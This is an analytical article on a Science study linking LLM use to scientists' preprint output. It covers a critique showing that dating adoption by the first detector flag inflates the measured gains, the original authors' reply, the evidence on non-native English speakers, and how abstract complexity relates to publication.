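To check whether a few fast-growing fields were responsible for the result, the researchers assigned each arXiv author to the field in which they had published most often before 2022, then estimated the increase separately for 148 fields. The estimates varied a lot in size, but they were positive in 138 fields, including all 86 with at least 200 authors. This is good evidence that the average didn't come from just one or two fields, but it can't rule out a flaw in the method that affects every field in the same way.

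The researchers also split the authors on each server into two groups by how many preprints each had posted from 2018 to 2021. The cutoff was seven on arXiv, five on bioRxiv and six on SSRN.

| Earlier output | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer preprints | 44.4% | 57.0% | 63.1% |
| More preprints | 33.9% | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Kusumegi and colleagues describe the first group as less experienced and conclude that it benefits slightly more. Given the margins of error in the supplement, only the difference on arXiv is clearly larger than chance would produce. "Less experienced" is also a loose label for people with at least four preprints in four years, some of whom may be senior scientists who seldom post their work. The comparison provides little evidence about students or other beginners, who aren't in the sample.

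### Who adopts, and when

The margins of error in these analyses are small. For the more prolific arXiv authors, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points. With this much data, most of the uncertainty comes from the assumptions rather than from chance.

One of these involves self-selection, which Kusumegi and colleagues list among their limitations. Author effects remove differences between people that stay the same throughout the 30 months, such as talent or the habits of a field, but not changes that happen at about the same time as adoption. If a biologist wins a grant, hires two postdocs and begins using ChatGPT in the same spring, she will post more papers afterwards, and the estimated effect of the LLM will include all the extra papers.

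The researchers know when a preprint appeared but not when its authors first used ChatGPT, and they say their adoption dates are therefore almost certainly later than the real ones. Some months of LLM use then fall into the "before" period, which would make a true effect look smaller.

They also acknowledge that the adoption date may be "endogenous to productivity", meaning that it may depend on the output it is supposed to explain. An author can be counted as an adopter only in a month when they post a paper, and someone who posts three papers that month has three chances of being flagged. The headline estimate leaves out the adoption month, which removes the most obvious distortion, but Renault and colleagues argue that the months before adoption are distorted too.

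## Does the method create the increase it measures?

The method almost certainly creates part of the increase. Renault and colleagues, three researchers in France, showed that if you date an author's adoption of LLMs by their first flagged paper, the author's output will seem to rise afterwards even when LLMs have no effect. When they replaced the LLM detector with meaningless flags and reran the analysis on arXiv papers, they found increases about as large as the published one. In their reply, Kusumegi and colleagues accept that this distortion exists but calculate that it is too small to explain the whole increase.

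### Why the months before adoption look quiet

If a detector flagged 30 percent of all papers at random, a physicist who had never used an LLM could still be counted as an adopter, and the month of her supposed adoption would likely be one of her busier ones. She cannot be flagged in a month when she posts nothing. The chance of at least one flag is 30 percent in a month with one paper, 51 percent with two, and 76 percent with four.

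The Science study left the adoption month out of its headline estimates, which deals with that month but not with the ones before it. A researcher's adoption month is the first in which the detector flags one of her papers, so every earlier month in which it could have flagged her must be free of flagged papers. If she had posted four papers in one of those months, the detector would probably have flagged at least one, and that month would have become her adoption month. The period before adoption therefore includes too many months in which she posted little or nothing. The months after adoption don't have to meet any condition, so they include the usual mix of busy and quiet ones. As a result, her output appears to rise and stay higher even if she has changed nothing.

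Renault and colleagues describe this as a combination of size-biased sampling and stopping-time selection. Size-biased sampling occurs, for example, when you ask students how big their classes are. Large classes are overrepresented in the answers because more students sit in them. In the same way, the detector finds too many busy months. Stopping-time selection occurs when the end of a period depends on what you are measuring, here the number of papers.

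The bias from first-detection timing is different from self-selection, which the Science paper had warned about. It would remain even if scientists started using LLMs on random dates.

### How large the false increase is

Suppose the detector flags each paper with the same probability p, independently of the others. All n papers in a month escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one flag is:

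q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To turn this into an average, we need to know how an author's papers fall across the months. The simplest assumption is a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate, m per month. Flagged and unflagged papers then behave like two separate streams, with averages of mp and m(1 − p). A month before the first flag contains nothing from the flagged stream, so its average is m(1 − p). A month after adoption contains both streams, so its average is m. The apparent growth is:

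m ÷ m(1 − p) = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

If p is 0.3, this comes to 1.43, a false increase of 43 percent. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the false increase is −log(1 − p), or 0.36. The author's usual output m cancels out, so the false increase is the same for someone who posts ten papers a year as for someone who posts one.

The Poisson assumption makes the arithmetic easy, but the bias doesn't depend on it. For any pattern of output y that varies around a mean μ, Renault and colleagues show that the average in the month before the first flag is:

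μ − Cov(y, q(y)) ÷ (1 − E[q(y)])

The covariance is positive because months with more papers are more likely to include a flagged one. The average before adoption is therefore below μ for any flag rate above 0% and below 100%.

The comparison group does not cancel this out, because the same rule also selects that group. Authors count as non-adopters only if the detector flagged none of their papers up to June 2024, so all their months from January 2023 onwards are free of flags too. Nobody could be flagged in 2022. The table shows the result for authors who all post 2.4 papers a year on average, assuming a flag rate of 30 percent and no effect from LLMs.

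| Period | Adopters, papers per year | Non-adopters, papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| January 2023 to the month before adoption | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| After the adoption month | 2.40 | 1.68 |

The two groups move together until adoption, then separate by 43 percent, just as they would if the effect were real. Similar trends before the event normally support a difference-in-differences study, but here the bias produces them by itself. The lack of an early divergence in the Science study is therefore much less reassuring than usual.

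A better detector wouldn't help much either. The flag rate p includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones, and Renault and colleagues point out that the bias would remain with a perfect detector. Suppose our physicist does start using an LLM in March, for everything she writes. If a perfect detector first flags her in July, she can't have posted any papers from March to June, because it would have flagged them. Those empty months count as "before". Dating adoption too late can make a true effect look smaller, as the Science authors thought it would, but these empty months make it look larger.

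### The simulation

To check whether the full regression matches the algebra, Renault and colleagues simulated a scientific community in which LLMs have no effect on output. It had 100,000 authors, about as many as the real arXiv sample, observed for 30 months. Each author's monthly output varied randomly around a fixed personal average. From the eleventh month, every paper had the same chance of being flagged. They ran the same type of event study as the Science paper on these data, once with adoption dated by the first flag and once with random dates, and repeated the whole exercise 1,000 times.

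With random adoption dates, the standard statistical test found a positive effect in 4.9 percent of cases, close to the 5 percent expected by chance. With first-flag dates, it found a positive effect in 99.8 percent of cases across the 17 months after adoption. Other modern versions of difference-in-differences gave similar results. The fault therefore lies in how the study defines adoption, and changing the estimator can't fix it.

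The 99.8 percent means that a sample of this size will almost always produce a statistically significant false effect. That effect may be small, because with 100,000 authors even a small bias is significant. How much of the published increase is false depends on the flag rate and on how real scientists publish, which we can't learn from a simulation.

### Meaningless flags on real papers

The study's public replication files contain counts for anonymised authors but no individual papers, so Renault and colleagues rebuilt the sample from arXiv's records and applied their own version of the detector. In their version of the event study, the coefficient averaged 0.36 over the 17 months after adoption. They then ran three placebo tests, which repeat the analysis in cases where the supposed cause can't have had any effect.

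In one test, the researchers flagged a paper if its abstract contained the ordinary word "data", "paper" or "find". In another, they flagged papers at random. In the third, they ran the whole analysis on the period from January 2020 to June 2022, as if ChatGPT had come out in December 2020. They still used the LLM detector in this test, but every flag had to be a mistake because ChatGPT had not yet been released.

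| What triggers a flag | Average coefficient | As a percentage increase |
|---|---|---|
| LLM detector, 2022 to 2024 | 0.36 | 43% |
| An ordinary word | 0.37 | 45% |
| A random draw | 0.30 | 35% |
| LLM detector, before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

The coefficient for "data" alone was 0.40, or a 49 percent increase. Putting the word "data" in an abstract does not make a researcher 49 percent more productive, so the method itself can produce an increase as large as the one in the Science study.

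Whether it did so in the Science study is harder to say, because the result of a placebo depends on how often it flags papers. The 0.30 for random flags is an average of three runs with flag rates that the critics chose themselves. The separate results show how much the choice matters:

| Share of papers flagged at random | Coefficient predicted by −log(1 − p) | Coefficient in arXiv data |
|---|---|---|
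| 10% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.44 |

In real data, the bias is larger than the formula predicts at every rate. This is probably because scientists' publications don't follow a Poisson process. Their papers come in bursts, and people who leave research end up among the non-adopters and lower that group's output.

By these figures, random flags would have to hit about 24 percent of papers to produce the full 0.36. The similar results for ordinary words (0.37) and the LLM detector (0.36) could just mean that the three words are more common than LLM flags, so the match is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. Renault and colleagues don't report what share of abstracts contains each word, but they do use the flag rate to explain their weakest result. They say the false increase was smaller before ChatGPT because the detector flagged fewer papers then.

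All the coefficients in these two tables are logarithmic. The published 36.2 percent may instead be an ordinary percentage increase. In that case, the original coefficient would be 0.31, and the replication's would be somewhat higher. This doesn't affect the placebo results, because the critics compare them with their own replication.

The critique first appeared in May 2026, and a version was later published in the journal PNAS. According to the PNAS abstract, Renault and colleagues added a test with "inverted treatment", which produced similar dynamics. The name suggests that they swapped the labels and dated adoption by the first paper that the detector did *not* flag. If so, it is a good test, because an author's first human-looking paper shouldn't make them more productive. The abstract ends by claiming that first-detection timing alone creates "spurious evidence of productivity gains",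 which is a stronger claim than the earlier text made.

### The month that the figure omits

The main figure in the Science article plots the monthly estimates but leaves out the adoption month. Renault and colleagues ran the original code from the replication files and restored the missing point. It showed output jumping far above its level in the months on either side.

Their theory predicts that output will jump in the adoption month and then fall back to a plateau. For authors who post 2.4 papers a year, with a flag rate of 30 percent, the formulas give an average of 0.14 papers in the month before adoption and 1.17 in the adoption month, more than eight times as many. The plateau is about 43 percent above the pre-adoption figure.

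Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the supplement. They leave the adoption month out of the overall estimate because adopters are "by definition more productive" then. This was sensible, since including the month would have inflated the result. Restoring it shows that the adoption date depends on the number of papers, but not whether LLMs raise output, because the jump would appear either way. The authors corrected for this dependence in the adoption month but didn't apply the same reasoning to the months before.

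### Two readings of one table

Both sides can cite in support the estimates that Kusumegi and colleagues made with stricter cut-offs. The table compares the arXiv results for all authors with the results after excluding authors who had ambiguous papers, meaning those that scored between 0.1 and the stricter cut-off.

| Cut-off | All authors | Without authors of ambiguous papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.371 | – |
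| 0.1 (used in the study) | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.353 |
| 0.2 | 0.297 | 0.356 |
| 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.375 |

The Science authors attribute the decline in the middle column to light users whom a strict detector misses or dates too late, which would make the lower estimates wrong. Renault and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a stricter detector flags fewer papers, which lowers p and therefore the bias. The lower estimates would then be closer to the truth.

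Once the ambiguous cases are excluded, the estimate no longer falls (right-hand column). This is consistent with both the Science paper's conclusion and the bias. With those cases removed, adopters can't have posted *any* paper scoring above 0.1 before their first clearly LLM-written one, and non-adopters can't have posted one at all. The quiet months are therefore selected as strictly as in the original analysis, whatever the upper cut-off, and the false increase should stay about the same. The arXiv estimate does, but those for bioRxiv and SSRN rise by about a fifth at the strictest cut-off. The simple formula doesn't predict that rise, although the sample of authors also changes.

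The Science paper's event studies provide further evidence. At high cut-offs, they show signs that output began to rise before the first detected use, as it would if people had started using LLMs before the detector flagged their papers. First-detection bias alone produces no such early rise when output is otherwise steady, but a burst of work lasting several months could, with or without an LLM. A cleaner test would be to flag papers at random, at the same rate as the detector for each cut-off, and see whether the gap between the real and random results also shrinks as the detector gets stricter.

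### The reply

Kusumegi and colleagues replied in the summer of 2026. They accept that the mechanism exists, calling it "real but bounded", and mainly dispute its size. The critics' random placebos flagged 10, 20 or 30 percent of papers, while the detector flagged 14.7 percent. When Kusumegi and colleagues reran the random placebo at that rate, the estimate with the real detector was still 0.119 higher.

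This is a good objection, and the critics' own results support it. At 14.7 percent, the formula gives a bias of 0.16, and the random placebos on arXiv suggest about 0.23, both well below 0.36. But the reply overstates the result. An excess of 0.119 corresponds to an increase of about 13 percent and is only a third of the coefficient in the critics' replication. By this calculation, the dating rule accounts for roughly the other two thirds.

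Even the remaining third may be too high, because the critics' random placebo can understate the bias. It gives every author's papers the same chance of a flag, but real flags probably cluster, since some people's writing style repeatedly triggers the detector. Suppose half of authors never trigger it and the other half trigger it with 29.4 percent of their papers. The overall rate is still 14.7 percent, but every adopter now comes from the second half, and their output would appear to rise by 42 percent over the month before adoption. This is an extreme case. It would also show up as a dip in adopters' output before adoption, and it would distort the overall estimate less, because that estimate also uses the months of 2022.

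The reply doesn't rest on the placebo alone. Kusumegi and colleagues also tried four designs meant to avoid the timing problem:

- They identified adopters in one year and compared their output in another, so that a busy month couldn't both trigger the flag and count towards the result.
- They repeated the difference-in-differences analysis with a more conservative control group.
- They related output to how intensively authors used LLMs, without any adoption date.
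- They classified papers by rank, which holds the share of flagged papers fixed.

All four tests gave positive estimates, though smaller than the original ones. When the authors ran the same tests on data from before ChatGPT, they found no effect. That check matters most because the tests have weaknesses of their own. Someone whose career is taking off in 2023 will post more papers that year, is more likely to have one flagged, and will probably still be busy in 2024. Comparing different years doesn't remove this momentum. But scientists had momentum before ChatGPT too, so if it explained the result, the earlier data should also show an effect. However, the detector flagged fewer papers in those years, which makes a null result somewhat easier to get.

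The reply makes a positive association on arXiv more believable than it was after the critique alone. It doesn't restore confidence in the figure of 36 percent, or try to. It says that the size of the association is specific to one generation of models and one period, and will change with the technology.

### What the critique leaves open

Renault and colleagues argue that an increase in output after the first flag isn't evidence that LLMs have an effect, because the increase would appear anyway. They never say that LLMs have no effect on output, and they explicitly decline to divide the published estimate into a real and a false part. LLMs could still save scientists a great deal of time.

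They also tested only arXiv. The dating rule is the same on bioRxiv and SSRN, so the bias must be present there too, but its size depends on flag rates and publishing habits, which may differ. If the published numbers are logarithmic, the simple formula implies that the bias alone would produce the whole bioRxiv estimate at a flag rate of 41 percent and the whole SSRN estimate at 45 percent. Those rates seem high for papers from 2023 and early 2024, but without placebo tests on those servers, nobody can say how much of the larger estimates is real.

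This bias makes many of the robustness checks in the Science paper look weaker. The researchers still found an increase when they changed the detector, divided the credit for papers among co-authors, restricted the sample to first and last authors, and examined 148 fields one by one. But all these analyses date adoption by the first flag. Since the bias is positive at any flag rate, it would push every estimate up, so finding an increase almost everywhere doesn't show whether the effect is real. The bias also affects comparisons between groups of authors, because a group whose papers are flagged more often will show a larger false increase.

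Other parts of the study don't depend on adoption dates. Kusumegi and colleagues examined writing and publication by comparing papers with each other, not the same author before and after a date. The critique doesn't apply to that comparison, or to the one between Bing and Google users, which uses the release date of Bing Chat. Their analysis of authors' reference lists does use the same adoption dates, but it measures what people cite, not how many papers they post.

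### Better ways to date adoption

According to Renault and colleagues, the bias disappears only if the definition of adoption doesn't depend on first detecting AI use in the author's own output. The most direct solution is to record when people use the tool. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* does this for more than 100,000 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, using logs of their AI use, so it doesn't have to infer from the finished code whether an AI wrote it. It compares matched developers before and after they take up successive kinds of tool. It estimates that coding activity rises by a cumulative 180 percent with autonomous coding agents, but that the number of projects rises by only 50 percent.

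A similar study of scientists would need account records from a company such as OpenAI, linked to the papers each person posted. The records would include the many uses of AI that leave no trace in an abstract. The study would still be subject to selection, because people tend to open a writing tool when they have something to write. A biologist, for example, might first subscribe in the month she finishes a manuscript. But the months before she subscribed could contain any number of papers, whatever their wording, so the study wouldn't impose the strict condition that creates the false increase.

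Dates that someone else chooses are better still, because they don't depend on any one person's output. If a university buys LLM access for all its staff in September, researchers can compare everyone there, including people who never log in, with everyone at a similar university that bought none. The comparison would probably understate the tool's effect, since many staff would already have been using a free version.

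A randomised trial would settle the question most convincingly. Researchers would recruit scientists, give a randomly chosen half of them a good LLM and some training, and count everyone's papers from the day of assignment. If participants posted about 2.4 preprints a year and output followed a Poisson distribution, a little over 400 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 13 percent increase within a year. Real output is more uneven than that, and much of the control group would use LLMs anyway, so a realistic trial would need several times as many people. It would also have to run for longer than a year in fields where a paper takes two years.

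## Did scientists who are not native English speakers gain the most?

Most leading journals publish in English, so scientists who grew up with another language have to do part of their job in a foreign one. Drafts take them longer, and reviewers may hold clumsy English against them. Older remedies take time or money. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) mention stays in English-speaking research environments and professional language editing. ChatGPT is quick and costs little or nothing. It saves native speakers time too, but less, because they already wrote faster in English. If LLMs raise output mainly by making writing easier, output should rise most among scientists who found writing hardest.

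Kusumegi and colleagues report that scientists who are not native English speakers gained the most from using LLMs, and think the effect is large enough to shift the share of scientific output towards countries where English isn't the native language. There is good evidence that scientists in many of those countries use LLMs more in their writing. The evidence that LLMs help each non-native speaker who uses them produce more additional papers than a native speaker is much weaker, partly because the Science study had no direct information about anyone's language.

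### Guessing language from names

The researchers used scientists' names and workplaces to infer whether they were native English speakers. They ran the names through two programs. One, trained on US census data and Florida voter registrations, sorts names into five racial groups. The other assigns each name one of 12 ethnicities, such as English, Chinese or Japanese. Kusumegi and colleagues put the accuracy of each program at about 85 percent. For location, they required at least 80 percent of an author's affiliations to be in one of two groups of countries: China, Korea and Japan, or the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

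A chemist named Kim who grew up in Los Angeles is therefore classed as having an Asian name, and a chemist from Lisbon may well be classed as having a Caucasian one. Where an arXiv record gives only initials, the programs have little more than a surname to use, and "Lee" can be Korean, Chinese or English. arXiv also doesn't require all authors to state where they work, so the researchers used the country of whoever submitted the paper and assumed that co-authors who mostly appear on papers from that country also work there. Under this rule, a British physicist who publishes mainly with a team in Beijing could be counted as working in China.

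"Caucasian" is an especially poor substitute for "native speaker". On arXiv, one program labelled 55.1 percent of authors as White, while the other labelled only 14.8 percent as English. The second program is weak at telling English names from French or German ones, but many people in the Caucasian group clearly have names from elsewhere in Europe, which don't show whether they grew up speaking English.

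Kusumegi and colleagues argue that such errors make their result conservative, which is true if the errors are random. In an invented example, LLMs raise output by 60 percent among non-native speakers and 20 percent among native speakers. If 15 percent of each group were misclassified, the estimates would be 54 and 26 percent, and the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 28.

Putting scientists in the wrong group can only make a difference between the groups look smaller, but language may not be the cause of that difference. Names and countries are also associated with different fields, institutions and pressures to publish. The estimated increase varied a lot between fields, and the researchers report no comparison of the name groups within fields.

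### The estimates by name and country

| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| East Asian names, any location | 43.0% | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| Asian names at Asian institutions | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, any location | 25.7% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Caucasian names in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

Kusumegi and colleagues give conflicting percentages for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions on arXiv. The figure is 43.0 percent in the text of the Science article but 37.7 percent in a chart caption, which gives 43.0 percent for everyone with an East Asian name. The caption is probably right, because the text describes the effect as even stronger in Asia only for bioRxiv and SSRN.

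If AI helps scientists mainly by making it easier to write in English, those with Asian names in the United States or Britain should gain less than their counterparts in Asia, because many are native speakers and others have worked in English for years. The arXiv results fit this explanation badly. The estimate for Asia is lower than the one for East Asian names everywhere, and barely above the average for all authors. When the researchers compared Asian-named authors in Asia directly with those in the four English-speaking countries, the difference was statistically significant only on bioRxiv.

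The results for Caucasian names are also puzzling. Leaving out everyone who works outside the four English-speaking countries lowers the estimates by only 0.3 to 2 points. If English skills were the main cause, including Italians and Poles working at home should have raised the estimates by more than that, unless the sample contains very few of them. European scientists may already write English well enough to gain little. Still, the table shows a difference between Asian and Caucasian names more clearly than one between non-native and native speakers.

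Kusumegi and colleagues also estimated the increase separately for 43 countries with at least 100 arXiv authors each, and found larger increases where English isn't the native language. They show only the spread within each of the two groups of countries, so readers can't tell whether Germany's increase was closer to China's or Canada's.

### Could the timing rule produce the gap?

All these estimates date adoption from an author's first flagged paper. As the previous section showed, this rule creates a false increase in output that grows with the share of papers the detector flags. Under the simple formula, the false increase is 25 percent when the detector flags 20 percent of papers and 67 percent when it flags 40 percent. A group that relies more on LLMs for its English will have more flagged papers, so it will show a larger increase even if nobody in it writes more papers.

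On arXiv, a modest difference in flag rates would be enough to produce a gap as large as the published one. Suppose the detector flags 10 percent of papers by Caucasian-named authors in English-speaking countries and 20 percent of papers by Asian-named authors in Asia. Both rates are invented, but they lie on either side of the 14.7 percent that Kusumegi and colleagues report for arXiv as a whole. The formula then gives false increases of 11 and 25 percent, a gap of 14 points, which is the same as the published gap between 23.7 and 37.7 percent. Renault and colleagues applied random flags to real arXiv papers, and at these rates the false increases were about 17 and 36 percent, an even wider gap.

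Two of the designs in the reply by Kusumegi and colleagues give corrected increases for arXiv that are easy to compare with the original. One gives about 7 percent, which they consider a lower bound, and the other gives 17 percent. The gap between the two groups of authors is therefore about as large as the whole association that remains after correction.

The gaps on bioRxiv and SSRN are much wider, at 49 and 43 points, and harder to explain this way. If both groups on bioRxiv had a real gain of 20 percent, the detector would have to flag 14 percent of papers in one group and 37 percent in the other to produce the published estimates. The higher rate is conceivable, since Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in 31 percent of all biomedical abstracts from 2024. But the Science data also include 2023, when fewer people used LLMs, so part of the gap on these two servers may well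 be real.

Detector errors could instead make the gap look too small. Wu and Yao's results for the United States and Russia suggest that the detector might wrongly flag more papers from English-speaking countries, which would inflate the estimates for those countries.

This argument is an inference. Renault and colleagues did not run a test by name or country, and neither their comment nor the reply gives flag rates for separate groups. A test would be fairly easy because arXiv's public records include authors' names. Researchers could flag papers at random within each group, at that group's own rate, and see how much of the gap remains.

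### Where AI-assisted writing grew fastest

The estimates published in Science describe the average adopter, and wider use of LLMs in a country doesn't mean a larger gain per user. If twice as many scientists in China as in Canada adopt LLMs, China's total output may rise more even if each Chinese user gains no more papers than a Canadian one.

The best evidence on AI use comes from biomedicine. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists ...*, analysed 2.06 million full papers accepted between 2021 and 2024. They used the same kind of word-frequency method as the Science study, but applied it to introductions and discussions, in papers with at least 30 sentences in those sections. The Science study relies on abstracts, which Liu, He and colleagues considered too short for a stable estimate of AI use in a single paper.

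The estimated share of AI-written sentences rose from 3.8 to 19.3 percent in non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7 to 17.1 percent in English-speaking ones. The abstract of the first version, *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (2025), describes this growth as about 400 percent against 183 percent. These percentages exaggerate the contrast because they are calculated from starting values that are mostly detector error, since the true share before ChatGPT must have been close to zero. The increases were 15.5 and 11.4 percentage points. After Liu and colleagues accounted for journal, subfield and some features of the papers, the difference was about 2 points.

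Countries varied widely around that small average. The share rose by 10.2 points in China but only 3.5 in the Netherlands, which ranks first in the index of adult English proficiency that Liu and colleagues used. Countries with lower proficiency tended to have larger increases (a rank correlation of −0.65). Liu and colleagues' two-way split is also crude, because it counts a country as English-speaking if at least 20 percent of the population speaks English, a group that includes South Korea, India and Egypt. The Science study classified South Korea as non-English-speaking.

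Liu and colleagues know where authors work but not their native languages, and the revised title refers to scientists "in Non-English-Speaking Countries". Because American laboratories employ many immigrants, the measured difference between countries probably understates the difference between native and non-native speakers. The results for first authors, who usually write the draft, give some support to an explanation based on language. In non-English-speaking countries, their AI use rose by about the same amount regardless of career stage or citations. Among corresponding authors, who often oversee a project, AI use rose more for junior and less-cited scientists in both groups of countries.

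### Closer to American English

Filimonovic and colleagues asked whether papers by authors in non-English-speaking countries now read more like American ones. They took 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 and used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. They then measured how close each list was to the lists for papers by purely American teams in the same field and year. For example, they compared Swiss chemistry papers from 2022 with American chemistry papers from 2022.

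The researchers counted a paper as AI-assisted if it contained at least one word from a list of typical LLM vocabulary whose use in the field had at least quadrupled since 2021. These papers moved closer to the American benchmark relative to other papers, by 0.15 percent in 2023 and 0.4 percent in 2024. The 2024 shift is only about a tenth of the standard deviation between papers. The shift was larger for single-country teams, languages distant from English and lower-impact journals. It persisted when the researchers compared the papers only with American work from 2021, so the spread of LLMs among Americans can't explain it.

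Reading this as better English has two problems. First, SciBERT's similarity scores reflect topic as well as style. Similarity in the life sciences fell in 2023, which Filimonovic and colleagues attribute to the decline of Covid research. Second, the flagged papers come from different kinds of writers in different years. Writers who used "delve" in 2021 chose the word themselves, while many who used it in 2024 got it from an LLM. When the researchers required two such words to flag a paper instead of one, the change in 2023 disappeared and the change in 2024 shrank.

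Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, measured the language of 21.36 million abstracts. In 2024, vocabulary became more complex and sentence structure became simpler. The change was larger in countries such as China and Japan than in English-speaking countries, while the change in Germany and France was similar to that in English-speaking countries. A stricter comparison used 2.47 million papers by Chinese-named authors at Chinese institutions and 331,000 by English-named authors in the United States and Britain. The difference remained but was small for any one feature. For example, words in the Chinese papers became about 0.1 characters longer on average. Lin and colleagues classified names with one of the programs used in the Science study, so both studies share that program's errors.

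In an experiment, they also asked ChatGPT to polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had written in 2020, and got the same combination of denser vocabulary and simpler sentences. Three other LLMs had a similar effect, as did polishing abstracts by authors with English names. This makes LLMs a likely cause of the change in 2024. Lin and colleagues worry that the new prose is harder for non-specialists to read.

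More polished English could help scientists get more papers accepted even if they don't submit more. Christian Rutzer, one of the Basel researchers, told Science|Business that some English speakers may have had an advantage because their work was "better in the language but not in the content". If reviewers can no longer see that difference in language, they may accept more papers by scientists who aren't native speakers. The Basel study didn't examine acceptance rates.

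### More papers

Liu and Lin also studied output, but neither dated adoption from a scientist's first flagged paper. Among the first authors Liu studied, a rise of 10 percentage points in the AI share went with about 0.25 more papers over two years. The association was stronger in non-English-speaking countries, but only by about 0.04 papers per scientist.

Even this difference is doubtful because of how Liu and colleagues measured AI use. They took the highest score among each author's papers before ChatGPT and the highest afterwards. As in the Science study, publishing more therefore makes an author look more like an AI user.

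Lin and colleagues found that where authors' vocabulary had become more complex, non-native speakers' output improved relative to native speakers'. This comparison doesn't rely on the detector, but vocabulary can change for many reasons. A physicist who joins a large biology collaboration will use different words and probably publish more, with or without an LLM. A separate study of social scientists also finds gains outside English-speaking countries.

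Lin and colleagues found that English-speaking countries' share of publications fell between 2020 and 2024 while China's rose. But that period starts almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures don't show how much LLMs contributed to the shift.

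## Were the AI-assisted papers worse?

The Science study doesn't show that papers written with AI contained worse research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how dense the prose of each abstract was and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by mid-2024, but they didn't check whether any paper's results were correct. Denser abstracts were associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without detectable signs of LLM use, and a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers.

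Kusumegi and colleagues point out in their reply to the critique that the dispute over output doesn't concern this finding. The finding's main weakness is its use of publication as a measure of quality.

### Scoring the prose

To score the abstracts, Kusumegi and colleagues used a formula that Rudolf Flesch published in 1948 to rate how easy a text is to read. They reversed its sign, so that harder texts score higher:

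writing complexity = 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) + 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words) − 206.835

They applied it only to abstracts of at least 100 words, but two invented sentences can show how it works. The first is plain: "We tested the compound in seventy diabetic mice and found that it reduced their glucose levels within seven days." It has 19 words and 31 syllables, so its score is 19.3 + 138.0 − 206.8, or about −50.

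A denser version of the same result might read: "In a group of seventy diabetic mice, administration of the compound produced a significant reduction in blood glucose concentration within seven days, suggesting therapeutic potential." This has 25 words and 54 syllables and scores about 1. Both sentences' scores are within the range of the study's charts, roughly −75 to 25. Longer words account for 45 of the 51 points between the two sentences, and the longer sentence accounts for the other 6.

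The formula doesn't account for meaning. An immunologist who has to write "immunohistochemistry" gets a higher score than a mathematician who writes about groups and rings, regardless of the quality of their ideas. A high score also doesn't always mean that readers struggle. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had 297 people with a computer science background edit abstracts written by humans and by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Editors who didn't know the source rated the AI abstracts 73 out of 100 for readability on average, and the human ones 68.

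### The reversal

The researchers recorded whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published each preprint by June 2024, and used this as a proxy for quality. They checked about 178,000 preprints on arXiv, 59,000 on bioRxiv and 32,000 on SSRN, all posted since January 2023.

LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex than the others on all three servers, both for authors with Asian names and for those with White names. The table shows how much the odds of publication (the chance of publication divided by the chance of no publication) change within each group when complexity rises by 50 points, roughly the difference between the two sentences about mice.

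| Server | Ordinary papers | LLM-assisted papers | Ordinary papers, with controls | LLM-assisted papers, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +22% | −36% | +11% | −10% |
| bioRxiv | +11% | −18% | +11% | −10% |
| SSRN | +49% | −22% | +35% | −14% |

These percentages follow from regression coefficients in the supplement, which lists two models for each server. The second model also controls for a preprint's field and the month it appeared. The coefficients have only three decimal places, so each percentage could be off by a few points.

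All the signs match the description in the Science article. But the article's chart shows the arXiv results without controls, which make a big difference for arXiv. Suppose an arXiv paper with a plain abstract has a 45 percent chance of publication. Without controls, a paper with a dense abstract has a 50 percent chance if it is ordinary and a 34 percent chance if it is LLM-assisted. With controls, the chances are 47.5 and 42.5 percent. Most of the steep decline in the chart therefore comes from differences in when the papers appeared and what they were about.

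Kusumegi and colleagues call the result the "rapid erosion of a traditional heuristic", meaning that editors can no longer use polished prose as a rough guide to good work. This guide was never very useful on arXiv and bioRxiv, where an editor who preferred dense abstracts would have improved the odds of picking good work by about a tenth. It was more useful on SSRN.

It also isn't certain that the relation reverses once the controls are in place. The supplement shows that complexity matters differently in the two groups on every server, but that doesn't establish that the relation among LLM-assisted papers is negative. Given the margins of error, a flat line for those papers would probably also fit the data from bioRxiv and SSRN. Complexity would then no longer indicate anything in LLM-assisted papers, which is a weaker claim than the one in the article.

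### Did journals publish fewer of them?

Many readers took the finding to mean that AI-assisted papers fail peer review more often. In its press release, *AI gives scientists a boost*, Cornell makes that claim only about papers with high complexity scores, but it also infers that reviewers saw "little scientific value" in many of them.

The models with controls allow a direct comparison between the groups. For two preprints from the same month and field with equally complex abstracts, the difference in log-odds between the LLM-assisted one and the ordinary one is:

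- arXiv: −0.233 − 0.004 × complexity
- bioRxiv: −0.083 − 0.004 × complexity
- SSRN: −0.197 − 0.009 × complexity

The first number in each line is the gap between the groups for an abstract with a complexity of exactly 0, not the overall gap. The next table converts the formulas into odds and compares an LLM-assisted paper with an ordinary one at four levels of complexity.

| Complexity of both abstracts | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
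|---|---|---|---|
| −50 (plain) | 3% lower | 12% higher | 29% higher |
| −25 | 12% lower | 2% higher | 3% higher |
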